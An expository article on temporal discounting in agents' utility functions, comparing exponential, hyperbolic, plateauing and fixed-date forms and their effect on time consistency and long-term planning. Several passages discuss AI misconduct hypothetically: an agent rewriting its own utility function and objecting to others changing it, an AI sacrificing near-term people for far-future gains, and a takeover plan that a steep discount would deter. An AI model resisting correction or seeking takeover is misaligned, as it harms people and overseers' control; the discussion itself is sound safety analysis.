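# Temporal discounting in an AI's utility function: exponential, plateauing and time-symmetric forms and how they change behaviour

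## What is a discount function, and from when is the discount counted?

Temporal discounting means giving the same good more or less weight according to when it happens. An agent that adds up value over time, such as a person, a state or an AI system, can multiply the value at each moment by a weight that depends on the moment. The agent's discount function assigns these weights. Economists use discount functions to model saving and investment, and computer scientists write them into the objectives of learning agents. The most common form is exponential, with a weight that shrinks by the same proportion every year. Exponential weights keep growing towards the past, whereas those of a plateauing function level off. A time-symmetric function falls equally before and after a chosen date. Two agents with the same tastes and beliefs may try to benefit different periods of history if their discount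 functions differ.

### The discounted sum

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent often cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. For example, an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

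Most outcomes stretch over time, so the agent needs a way to turn a whole history into one number. Let u(t) stand for the value of what happens at time t, and D(t) for the weight the agent gives to that time. The utility of the history is the discounted sum:

U = Σ D(t) · u(t)

Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares D to an exchange rate that converts tomorrow's value into today's, much as a bank converts yen into dollars. By convention, D equals 1 at the reference date, the moment from which the agent counts the discount. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, because doubling every weight doubles every option's total and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

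The formula makes assumptions that are easy to miss. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) points out that an agent maximising a plain sum can't care about the pattern of a life. For example, it can't prefer steady contentment to a mix of highs and lows with the same discounted total. In the standard model, the value of tonight's dinner also can't depend on what the agent ate yesterday, and the same D applies to every kind of good.

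The discount rate is the proportion by which the weight falls per unit of time. At 10% a year, each year's weight is 0.9 times the previous year's, so D(t) = 0.9^t. The weight is about 0.35 after 10 years and about 0.0006 after 70, so a benefit 70 years away must be about 1,600 times as large as a present one to count equally. At 1% a year, the weight after 70 years is still 0.49. Some economists, including Frederick and colleagues, instead write the weight as 1/(1+ρ)^t. With ρ at 10%, this gives 0.39 after 10 years and 0.0013 after 70, about twice the 70-year weight under the first convention. Over a year or two, the two conventions give nearly the same weight.

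### Why give an agent a discount at all?

One reason to discount is that it can keep total reward finite. If an agent may run forever, a policy that earns one unit per step and a policy that earns a hundred both add up to infinity, so the agent has no ground for preferring the second. With D(t) = 0.9^t, the totals are 10 and 1,000, and the agent can compare them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training agents by reward, gives this as a mathematical advantage of discounting and adds that discounting helps value estimates converge. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by repeatedly recomputing it from the values of the situations that may follow, and a per-step factor below 1 shrinks the error in each round.

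Not every discount function keeps total utility finite over endless time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, observe that the weights of a hyperbolic discount, 1/(1+kt), themselves add up to infinity. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, used a method that does not need discounting. He supposed that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and added up the amount by which each moment falls short of it. For a community that reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, the total shortfall is finite even over endless time, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest.

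A discount also limits how far ahead an agent plans. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures this limit by the effective horizon, the stretch of time that contains all but a small fraction of the discount function's total weight. With a factor of 0.9 per step, less than 1% of the weight lies beyond step 44, while a factor of 0.99 moves that point to step 459. A designer can therefore control how short-sighted the agent is by choosing the factor, and Lattimore and Hutter count this explicit control among the advantages of a discount function.

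The remaining reason is uncertainty. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of ending at each step. It collects the reward at step t only if it is still running then, so the reward's expected value shrinks with t even if the agent cares about all times equally. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that, for a known constant hazard λ, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), or γ^t with γ = e^(−λ). The discount factor γ is therefore the probability of continuing for one more step. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) starts instead from a discounted sum over an endless life, which equals the expected undiscounted sum over a life of random length. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods.

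This last reason is instrumental. The agent gives later times less weight because it is less likely to get anything from them, and it would stop discounting if it learned that the danger had passed. An agent that cares less about later times in themselves would keep discounting even if it were certain to survive. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner. Callender recounts that the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons had already separated the two in his formula, which multiplied the marginal utility of a good by its probability and then by a factor for its remoteness. Jevons thought a person of perfect foresight would leave out the remoteness factor.

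Confusing time preference with risk leads to double counting. An agent with a 10% yearly risk of destruction and no time preference should give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. If its designer includes that risk in the agent's beliefs and also adds a 10% discount to the utility function "for uncertainty", the effective yearly factor is 0.81, and a benefit ten years away gets a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.35.

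For this reason, some theorists would keep the discount out of the utility function. *Event-Driven Models* (2019) treats discounting as part of an agent's strategy, says that less certain agents should discount more, and calls it a mistake to use discounting to judge which of two lives is better. Lattimore and Hutter report a related proposal, in which the environment determines the risks and rewards of waiting. This limits the theory to environments whose rewards shrink enough over time for the total to stay finite.

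### Ramsey and Samuelson

The two authors usually credited with discounted utility did not recommend it. One of them, Ramsey, wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed no discounting of later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to weakness of the imagination. He still worked out how a constant discount rate would change his results, and gave an example in which utility loses half its weight every century (roughly 0.7% a year).

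Ramsey may have been less strict about discounting in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) compare his paper with an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. They endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation for the difference, which is that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate appropriate for a whole society in the paper.

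The American economist Paul Samuelson published the general formula in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that his main aim was to measure utility on a definite scale, and that he needed people to spread their spending over time so that he could infer the scale from their choices. He therefore assumed that a person maximises the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is the rate of spending and π is a constant discount rate. He called this assumption "completely arbitrary" and denied any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway. Frederick and colleagues judge that they did so because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

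### Three reference dates

A weight of 0.35 "after ten years" is ambiguous until we specify when the ten years begin. There are three natural starting points. The first is a fixed calendar date, which is the same for every agent. The second is the agent's creation, as in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward at the agent's k-th step has the k-th weight regardless of the agent's current step. The third is the current time, so the starting point moves forward with the agent. This is the usual practice in economics, and Lattimore and Hutter call it a sliding discount.

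Suppose an agent must choose in 2030 between option A, worth 10 units in 2031, and option B, worth 15 units in 2036. Its discount function is hyperbolic, 1/(1+n), where n is the number of years since the reference date. The agent came into existence in 2028, and the fixed date is 2000.

| Reference date | Years to A and to B | Weighted value of A | Weighted value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
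| Fixed date (2000) | 31 and 36 | 10/32 = 0.31 | 15/37 = 0.41 | B |
| Creation (2028) | 3 and 8 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 15/9 = 1.67 | A |
| Moving now (2030) | 1 and 6 | 10/2 = 5.00 | 15/7 = 2.14 | A |

The last two rows agree here only because the agent is young. Only the fixed date gives the same answer for all agents in all years. An older agent, built in 2010 and counting from its creation, would choose B, by 0.56 to 0.45, so two otherwise identical agents can disagree about the same options only because they were built in different years. If the older agent counts from the current date instead, its preference changes over time. In 2015 it prefers B, by 0.68 to 0.59, but by 2030 it has switched to A.

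With an exponential discount, the reference date would not have affected the comparison. At 10% a year, the five-year gap multiplies B's value by 0.59 relative to A's, so B counts as 8.9 against A's 10 from any starting point. Fievet quotes Samuelson's remark that his results do not change if the person always discounts from the present moment rather than from the beginning of the period. This may be part of why so many presentations of the model never mention a reference date.

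*Event-Driven Models* objects to counting the discount from the initial moment because this makes the beginning of a life much more important than its end. The objection has force when we evaluate whole lives, but less when we consider how an agent acts in the middle of its life. By its fiftieth year, such an agent gives tiny weights to everything it can still affect, but only the ratios between those weights determine what it does.

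When the discount is counted from a moving now, the value of a payment due on a fixed date changes as that date approaches. *Indexical utility* (Spohn, 2024) illustrates this with someone to whom receiving $100 now is worth 10 and receiving it in a year is worth 9. On 1 January 2023, $100 due on 1 January 2024 is worth 9 to them, and on the due date it is worth 10, although their values for "$100 now" and "$100 in a year" haven't changed. To convert between these values and the values of payments on particular dates, the person must know today's date. If they are unsure of it, they have to average over the dates it might be.

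### Weights for the past

The standard formulas start at the present and run forwards. In the version that Frederick and colleagues give, the sum begins at a delay of zero, and in reinforcement learning it begins with the next reward. Lattimore and Hutter say that the weights for times before the present are "unimportant" to their results. This is correct for their purposes, because past rewards cancel out when an agent compares its options. If the agent has already collected 40 units, those units add the same amount to the total of every option still open, whether their weight is 1 or 1,000.

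Two agents can therefore have the same weights for the future and very different weights for the past, and no ordinary choice they make will reveal the difference. Neither economic data nor the usual mathematics of learning agents determines what D should be before the reference date. A designer who uses 0.9^t for all t is also choosing weights for the past, perhaps without noticing. Those weights reach 2.9 at ten years before the reference date and keep growing without limit further back.

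The reasons for discounting do not support that extension. A survival probability cannot exceed 1, so the argument from uncertainty does not justify a weight above 1 at any date. A planning horizon concerns only the future. If the past might be endless, the need for finite sums would be a reason for weights to shrink further into the past as well.

Leaving D undefined before the reference date can matter even for an agent that doesn't care about history. If the reference date is fixed at 2050, an agent working in 2030 has twenty years ahead of it that fall on the "past" side of its discount function, and it cannot rank its options until D is defined there. The weights for times before the present start to matter when the agent's options affect those times differently, or when the agent is unsure what time it is and must allow that it may be acting much earlier than it seems.

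## Why is the exponential the usual choice?

The discounted sum works with almost any set of weights. The exponential is popular partly because it resembles compound interest, but *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) finds no reason why the discount rate should be constant, and notes that even in finance, long-term rates can differ widely from short-term ones. A society may also lack a constant rate even when each of its members has one. If one member multiplies the weight by 0.9 each year and another by 0.5, and the society averages their weights, the average falls by 30% in the first year, 24% in the second and 19% in the third.

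In the 1950s and 1960s, economists found a stronger case for the exponential, based on two properties. Stationarity means that the ranking of two dated outcomes does not change when both are delayed by the same amount. Time consistency means that an agent ranks its remaining plans the same way later as it did earlier. An exponential discounter has both properties, but an agent can have one without the other, and much of the debate about rational discounting depends on the distinction between them.

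### From stationarity to the exponential

Let the discount depend only on the delay, and suppose an agent is indifferent between a good worth a today and a good worth b after a delay of s. Then a = D(s) · b. If its preferences are stationary, it is still indifferent when both goods arrive later by a further time t, so D(t) · a = D(s+t) · b. Replacing a with D(s) · b and dividing by b gives:

D(s+t) = D(s) · D(t)

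Setting s and t both to one day in this equation gives D(2) = D(1)², and adding one day at a time gives D(n) = D(1)^n. For half a day, D(½) · D(½) = D(1), so D(½) is the square root of D(1), and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. If D has no jumps, it must be γ^t for all t, where γ = D(1). The equation also has erratic solutions, but we can exclude them by requiring that the weight never rises as the delay grows. Not discounting at all is the case γ = 1.

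If we allow negative delays, the equation also determines the weights for the past. Setting s = −t gives D(−t) · D(t) = D(0) = 1, so D(−t) = 1/D(t). However, the usual axioms do not cover negative delays. In the version in Callender's (2023) *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, every date is zero or later.

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting from axioms about preferences over whole streams of consumption. Callender identifies stationarity as the crucial axiom in this derivation and the later ones. For streams, it means that adding the same first day to two streams does not change their ranking. If an agent prefers fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables starting today, it must have the same preference starting tomorrow, whatever it eats today. When the value of each day is independent of the other days, the value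 of a stream takes a simple form:

value of the stream = u(today) + γ · value of the rest

The factor γ is the same every day. Applying the formula again to "the rest" gives the second day a weight of γ, the third day γ², and so on.

### Preference reversals

A hyperbolic discounter violates stationarity. Suppose its weight after t days is D(t) = 1/(1+t), and it must choose between 10 units on one day and 15 units on the next. The table compares it with two exponential discounters.

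| Option | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | Exponential, 0.9^t | Exponential, 0.5^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 in ten days | 0.91 | 3.49 | 0.0098 |
| 15 in eleven days | 1.25 | 4.71 | 0.0073 |

The hyperbolic agent prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, but 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten. No exponential discounter can have both preferences, because it values the later option at 1.5γ times the earlier one at every delay. It waits if γ is above 2/3 and takes the earlier option if γ is below 2/3, however far off the options are. The hyperbolic agent's discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the rate for 1/(1+kt) as k/(1+kt). With k = 1, this is 100% a day at the start and 9% a day after ten days, so the agent minds a one-day wait much less when it is further in the future.

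If the agent always measures delays from the current day, it will abandon its plan. On day 0 it intends to skip the 10 units on day 10 and collect the 15 on day 11. It still intends to do so on day 8, when the 15 is worth 3.75 to it and the 10 is worth 3.33. On day 9 the two options tie at 5, and on day 10 it takes the 10, though it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter cite an experiment in which many people showed a similar pattern, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

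In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz proved that if a person discounts each date by its distance from the present, only an exponential discount guarantees that they will stick to a plan they keep re-evaluating. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) expresses his condition in terms of the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which a person would trade consumption on one future date for consumption on another. This rate stays the same as the two dates approach if the discount is exponential, but any other discount of this kind makes it change just because time passes. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would give up a unit on day 10 for 1.09 units on day 11, but on day 10 it would require 2.

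In some environments, an agent that keeps abandoning its plans gets no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe one in which an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that values rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores later steps, always plans to wait one more step and then collect. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never collects. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often use short fixed horizons without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

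### A fixed reference date also prevents reversals

Strotz assumed that the weights slide forward with the person. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped this assumption and let the agent use a different list of weights at every step. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. They proved that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that:

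d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

The weights for the remaining steps must always equal the original weights times a common factor. This is sufficient to prevent reversals because only the ratios between weights affect behaviour. To see why it is also necessary, suppose the later weights are not a multiple of the original ones. The ratio between the weights of some two dates must then have changed, so we can construct an offer on which the earlier and later selves disagree. For example, the hyperbolic agent with a moving now gives day 11 a weight 0.92 times that of day 10 when it is day 0, but only 0.5 times when it is day 10. It will reverse its choice whenever the day 10 reward divided by the day 11 reward lies between 0.5 and 0.92, as it does for rewards of 10 and 15, where the ratio is 0.67.

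An agent that counts from a fixed date meets the condition whatever the shape of its discount function, because the weight it gives each date never changes. If the hyperbolic agent always counts from day 0, on day 10 it still gives that day a weight of 1/11 and the next day 1/12, so it waits for the 15 as planned. Lattimore and Hutter give two other examples of consistent discounts. One has a weight of 1 up to a fixed final step and 0 afterwards. The other is the power discount t^(−β), where t is the agent's age and β is greater than 1. An agent with this discount looks ahead by a distance roughly proportional to its age, but it never reverses a plan.

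Strotz's result follows as a special case. If the weights depend only on the delay, then moving from step 1 to step 2 shortens every delay by one step. By the theorem, this must multiply every remaining weight by the same number, α_2. Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α_2, which makes the discount exponential. The exponential is required only if the agent must keep to its plans and its weights must depend on delay alone. A designer who gives up the second requirement can use a hyperbolic, plateauing or time-symmetric function without making the agent inconsistent.

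*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tested some of this theory in AIXIjs, a simulator for general reinforcement-learning agents. The paper added support for arbitrary discount functions to the simulator and compared exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple environment. The agent's behaviour matched the theoretical predictions. The agent already knew its environment, so the experiment provides little evidence about how discounting affects an agent that is still learning.

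Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter use the agent's first list of weights to measure how much value it loses because its later selves use different lists. Apart from a negligible remainder, this loss is at most the sum of the changes from each list to the next. Rounding errors in a consistent discount therefore cannot cause behaviour like the endless waiting above.

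### Why an agent would fix the date itself

An agent with a moving, non-exponential discount has a reason to stop it from moving. By its present weights, it does best if all its later selves use those same weights. Take the hyperbolic agent on day 0, facing the choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 on day 11. If it leaves its utility function unchanged, it can predict that it will take the 10, which is worth 0.91 to it today. If it rewrites the function so that "now" always refers to day 0, it will wait for the 15, worth 1.25 today. The rewrite gains it 0.34 in present value, so it should make the change if doing so loses less than that elsewhere.

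Rather than becoming an exponential discounter, the rewritten agent keeps its hyperbolic weights but measures delays from the day of the rewrite. Because its later selves now agree with it, it has no reason to make the same change again and would object if someone else tried to move that starting day to a later one.

An agent that can't rewrite itself can still restrict its own options. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning because they know they will be short-sighted in the evening. An agent that can't restrict its options can still take its later behaviour into account. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) applies this to a smoker who can either go through the hardship of quitting at some point or never quit and die painfully. Her discount is 1/(1+s), where s is the delay, and the best time to quit changes as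 she re-evaluates. A sophisticated smoker looks for a plan that none of her future selves will want to abandon, which is called "consistent planning".

These methods can be compared using an example from Lattimore and Hutter. The agent can take 4 units at the first step and nothing afterwards, or take 1 unit and choose again at the second step. The second choice is between 3 units immediately and 1 unit followed by 3 more at the third step. At the first step, the agent weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights the remaining two 3 and 1.

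| Approach | Rewards | Value by the first step's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without foreseeing the change | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Foresees the change but cannot prevent it | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Fixes its weights at the first step | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The agent without foresight sets out to earn the 9 and changes its mind halfway. The agent with foresight knows it would do the same, so it takes the 4. Only the agent that fixes its weights gets the outcome it considered best at the start.

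Even with foresight, an agent may have to choose between several policies. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's selves as players in a game and prove that, under their assumptions, there is always at least one policy from which no self would want to deviate. In the endless-waiting environment, one such policy collects at any odd step and yields 1/2, and another collects at any even step and yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the difficulty of choosing between such policies as another reason to use consistent discounts.

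Inconsistent agents are also harder to exploit than they may seem. A trader could charge the hyperbolic agent a small fee on day 0 to reserve the 15 units, and a second fee on day 10 to switch to the 10. This works on an agent that doesn't expect to change its mind, but one that does will refuse to pay the first fee unless the reservation is irrevocable, and then the trader cannot collect the second.

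### Does rationality require an exponential discount?

Strotz's theorem turned exponential discounting from a convenient formula into a standard of rational behaviour. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* compares the case for exponential discounting to a carrot and a stick. The carrot is a set of supposedly attractive axioms, and the stick is the threat that agents who discount in any other way will reverse their preferences and lose money.

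Callender objects that people who violate stationarity do not always reverse their preferences. Suppose someone today prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, but prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten. These preferences are about different options, so the person has not reversed anything, and never will if they still want the 15 when day 10 comes. To infer a reversal from a violation of stationarity, we need another condition, which the economist Yoram Halevy called invariance in 2015. A person's preferences are invariant if they stay the same when the options and the date of choice shift by the same amount of time. Halevy showed that any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third.

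| Discount | Stationarity | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential at a constant rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, from a moving now | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, from a fixed date | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential, but at a rate that changes from day to day | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows that stationarity alone does not prevent reversals. An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 on one day and 0.5 on the next is stationary on both days, but it will drop a plan to wait for the 15.

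An experimenter who questions people only once cannot distinguish the second row from the third. Callender describes a 2017 study by Wendy Janssens and colleagues, who offered people in rural Nigeria choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones on two occasions. In the study, 43.4% of participants violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. Violations of invariance were more common than violations of either consistency or stationarity. These results weaken the usual inference that people who give "hyperbolic" answers change their minds irrationally.

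Callender also doubts that every reversal is irrational. A person's tastes may change, and someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream doesn't have to keep choosing it. The possibility of exploitation also proves little if nobody is in a position to exploit the agent. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting* gives the example of an agent that discounts at 5% at every step except one, where it discounts at 4.99%. To profit from this, a trader would have to know about the odd step and be ready when it comes. Lattimore and Hutter's bound supports Callender here, since the agent can lose very little from such a small deviation.

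In another of Callender's examples, an exponential discounter with a very high rate spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. Strotz's theorem doesn't rule out this regret, because it concerns plans for the future, and by Monday the pleasures are in the past. If the agent's exponential weights extend backwards, it still thinks the weekend was worth it, because the ratio between the weights of the weekend and of later days has not changed. But people usually care less about a pleasure once it is over. To avoid both regret and changes of plan, the agent would need weights that grow towards the past. Callender notes that such weights would make people care more about the distant past than the recent past, and people don't.

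Despite these doubts, Callender has an argument for the exponential that he considers better. It starts from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good has no significance in itself, which he divides into two versions. On the tensed version, it should not matter whether a good is past, present or future, so preferences between dated goods should not change as the present moves (consistency). On the tenseless version, the calendar date should not matter, which gives invariance. Together, consistency and invariance imply stationarity and, with the other standard axioms, an exponential discount.

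The argument does not determine the discount rate, and even a rate of zero is consistent with it. Many neutralists, like Ramsey, accept only zero. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees with Callender that if discounting is rationally permissible at all, so is non-exponential discounting, but he defends zero as the correct standard. Callender suggests a stricter form of neutrality, under which even the time between two rewards must not affect the choice between them. This would imply a rate of zero.

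Invariance is the weaker premise, because calendar dates matter to people. They have birthdays, they age, and they expect to be dead by some dates. A neutralist can reply that these are reasons to care about birthdays and death, and that only a "pure" preference for one date over another is arbitrary. Callender thinks nobody can separate the pure part of a preference from the rest. Smartt (2023), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, denies that the principle against arbitrary preferences applies only to pure ones, so he thinks the difficulty of isolating pure preferences does not refute the principle.

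The philosopher Katie Steele defends the exponential without relying on this distinction, in a reply to Callender published in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). She agrees that non-exponential preferences can be reasonable. Her example is Margot, who loves oysters this week because she is on holiday and expects not to care for them once she is back at work. Margot violates invariance but never changes her mind about oysters on any given date. Steele proposes treating invariance as a modelling assumption instead of a rule of rationality. We describe the goods finely enough for the person's preferences to be invariant, and count any remaining effect of delay as their discount. If we treat "holiday oysters" and "routine oysters" as different goods, Margot does not discount at all.

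Another of Steele's characters, Amisha, is simply impatient. She cares a lot about getting oysters soon and little about getting them later, with almost no preference between one later time and another. She will feel the same way whenever we ask her. Her preferences are invariant but not stationary, so they are inconsistent. Steele concludes that an agent whose preferences fit a discounted-utility model throughout a period is rational if and only if it discounts exponentially. Callender says in his 2023 paper that he likes this response because it focuses on the real worry, preferences that change merely because the present moves.

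Steele's argument counts against a moving hyperbolic discount but not against a fixed-date one. Under her method, we would move the fixed weights into the utility function, so that a unit of value in 2040 and a unit in 2050 become different goods with different utilities. The agent then has a discount rate of zero, which is a special case of exponential discounting, and behaves as before. A designer who chooses a plateauing function with a fixed date can therefore accept her conclusion, but still faces the neutralist's objection that the chosen date is arbitrary.

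Silviu Pitis's axioms for reinforcement learning relax the constant rate in another way, by letting the discount factor depend on the agent's state and action. Suppose a robot's factor is 0.9 per step while it works and 0.99 while it is on standby. A reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.35 if the robot works in the meantime and 0.90 if it stays on standby, so neither the date nor the delay alone determines the weight. The robot still keeps to its plans, because the factors from the steps it has already taken multiply the value of every remaining option equally.

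## How does the form change what an agent does about the future?

An agent that discounts from a fixed date keeps to its plans whatever the shape of its discount function, so a designer cannot choose a shape on consistency alone. The shapes differ most in the weight they give to very distant times. Exponential discounting soon makes the distant future negligible. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weights shrink so slowly that the distant future keeps most of the total. A plateauing function falls at first and then levels off above zero, after which every year counts about the same.

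### Three tails

Let t be the number of years from now. The table compares an exponential discount, e^(−0.01t), with a hyperbolic one, 1/(1+0.01t), and one that never falls below a tenth of the present weight, 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t). All three start at 1 and fall by about 1% in the first year.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Floor at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after 100 years | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
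| Weight after 1,000 years | 0.000045 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| Weight after a million years | 10^−4343 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Total weight over endless time | 100 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Share of the first million years' weight that falls in the first 1,000 | 99.995% | 26% | 0.2% |

The three agents would behave much alike over the first century, but they value benefits in the far future very differently. To give up one unit today, the agent with the floor needs a benefit of 10 units in a million years, the hyperbolic agent needs about 10,000, and the exponential agent needs 10^4343. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so it is hard to see what could supply a benefit that large.

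The agents also treat delays in the far future differently. Suppose a benefit could arrive in one million years or in two million. The agent with the floor doesn't care which. The hyperbolic agent would accept the later date if the benefit doubled, while the exponential agent would again require it to be 10^4343 times larger.

If the total weight is infinite, an agent may again have to compare options that both add up to infinity. It can do this by comparing running totals and preferring the option that eventually stays ahead. This rule ranks a perpetual income of two units above a perpetual income of one. It doesn't help an agent that can always do better by waiting a little longer, which can happen when resources grow.

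### Goetz's argument that exponential discounters ignore the future

Phil Goetz argued in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that growth is too slow to make up for an exponential discount, even if a civilisation spreads across the galaxy and later centuries contain far more value than this one.

Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation that started from one point can have reached at most a sphere t light-years in radius. The volume of the sphere, and roughly the resources in it, grow as t³. If the value of each moment is proportional to the resources within reach, its discounted value is:

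t³ · e^(−rt)

The slope of this expression is t²(3 − rt)e^(−rt), which is zero at t = 3/r. At a discount rate of 1% a year, discounted value therefore peaks after 300 years. It then falls towards zero, and the first thousand years contain 99% of the total for all time. By year one million the civilisation could have 37 billion times the resources it had in year 300, but the discounted value of that year would be 10^−4331 times the peak. If space had more dimensions and resources grew as t^n, discounted value would peak at t = n/r and still fall towards zero afterwards.

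Goetz used the flat disc of the Milky Way, where the number of stars within reach grows roughly as t². He based his discount on investment returns and assumed that weights halve every ten years. He calculated that only 3.3% of the total value arrives after the first ten years. A commenter redid the integral and correctly found that 3.3% arrives in the first ten years and about 97% afterwards. If a is the discount rate, the share of value that arrives after year T is e^(−aT)(1 + aT + (aT)²/2), which is 0.967 for T = 10. The corrected horizon is later but still exists, since only about 3% of the value arrives after the first century.

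A mind that runs faster than ours and discounts by its own experienced time would have a much shorter horizon in calendar years. If it lives through 100 years in each calendar year, all but a fraction of about 2 × 10^−27 of the value arrives within ten calendar years. Goetz concluded that an exponential discounter need not consider expanding beyond its planet, and that even the eventual extinction of all life would hardly affect its calculations. He thought this might be a reason not to hand the universe over to a rational maximiser of expected utility.

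### The replies

Some readers took the argument as a reason to reject exponential discounting. People pay for research that may only help later generations, and one commenter observed that they don't care much more about those living 100 generations from now than about those living 101 from now. A discount with a floor fits this attitude well, whereas an exponential discount makes the gap between generations 100 and 101 proportionally as large as the gap between this generation and the next.

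Goetz answered that only exponential discounting is consistent. Another commenter pointed out that the proof covers only agents whose discount weights move with the present. It would not apply to an agent that adopted a fixed schedule of weights, which agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

A further reply was that investment returns may not reveal a discount on value. An investor who cares only about what they can buy in the distant future still prefers to get money early, because they can invest it in the meantime. They therefore discount money at the market rate without discounting value. Today they make the same investments as someone who cares less about later years, but the two will behave differently if returns fall.

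Goetz's own assumptions imply that returns should fall, because an economy limited by the speed of light cannot keep doubling every ten years. Resources that grow as t³ have a growth rate of 3/t, which is 1% a year in year 300 and 0.003% in year 100,000. If returns fell in step with growth, the investor's weights would shrink as 1/t³ and exactly cancel the growth in resources, so no century would dominate. This reply is stronger than the others because it accepts the physics and removes the evidence for a permanent exponential discount.

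Goetz credits Carl Shulman with noticing a loophole. Unknown physics might allow resources to grow exponentially forever. If they grew at 2% a year and the agent discounted at 1%, discounted value would rise by 1% a year. An agent that gave this a one-in-a-million chance would still get an infinite expected total from it. After about 1,400 years, that possibility alone would contribute more expected value per year than the present does. An exponential discounter may therefore care a great deal about the future, but only about futures in which its picture of physics is wrong.

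An agent that discounts by experienced time could put itself in storage while others colonise the galaxy, as one reply noted. It would experience no time in storage, so its discount would not reduce the value of the results it woke up to.

### What a hyperbolic discounter would do instead

If resources grow as t³, the discounted value of year t under a hyperbolic discount is t³/(1+kt). For large t this is roughly t²/k, so the total up to year T is about T³/(3k), which grows without limit. Once the civilisation has filled its galaxy and its resources stay constant, the total still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. A power discount t^(−β) gives a finite total for any β above 1 when resources are constant, but requires β above 4 when they grow as t³.

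If an agent can use its resources only once, an exponential discounter with a rate of 1% uses them in year 300. A hyperbolic discounter has no best date, because a later date is always better, so it can follow its plan perfectly and still wait forever. A discount function with a floor has the same effect, because it eventually treats all distant years alike. A commenter on Goetz's post raised this worry about agents with no time preference, asking when they would stop preparing and start to enjoy life.

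Hyperbolic weights also make an agent willing to sacrifice the near future. If the expansion lasts a million years and k is 1% a year, the first thousand years hold less than a billionth of the total discounted value. The agent would give up everything in those years for a one-in-a-billion increase in its chance of securing the rest. Goetz made a similar point against his own side, that an AI that ignores the far future may neglect to colonise space, but it won't kill 90% of the people on Earth because they threaten a delicate transition.

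### A steep discount as a safety measure

Because exponential discounters give little weight to distant rewards, a designer might use this kind of discounting to make a powerful AI safer to test. One proposal is to give the AI a very short half-life (the delay that halves a result's value). Suppose the AI makes paperclips and could take over the world with a plan that begins with a ten-minute phone call and takes six months. If it barely values anything six months away, it will skip the phone call and keep making paperclips in the ordinary way.

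The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter, so taking it over might multiply the AI's output by something like 10^30. That is close to 2^100, so a takeover lasting more than 100 half-lives is not worth any loss of ordinary production. With a half-life of one second, the AI would ignore any takeover plan that takes longer than 100 seconds. This limit depends little on the estimated gain, because a gain a million times larger adds only 20 half-lives.

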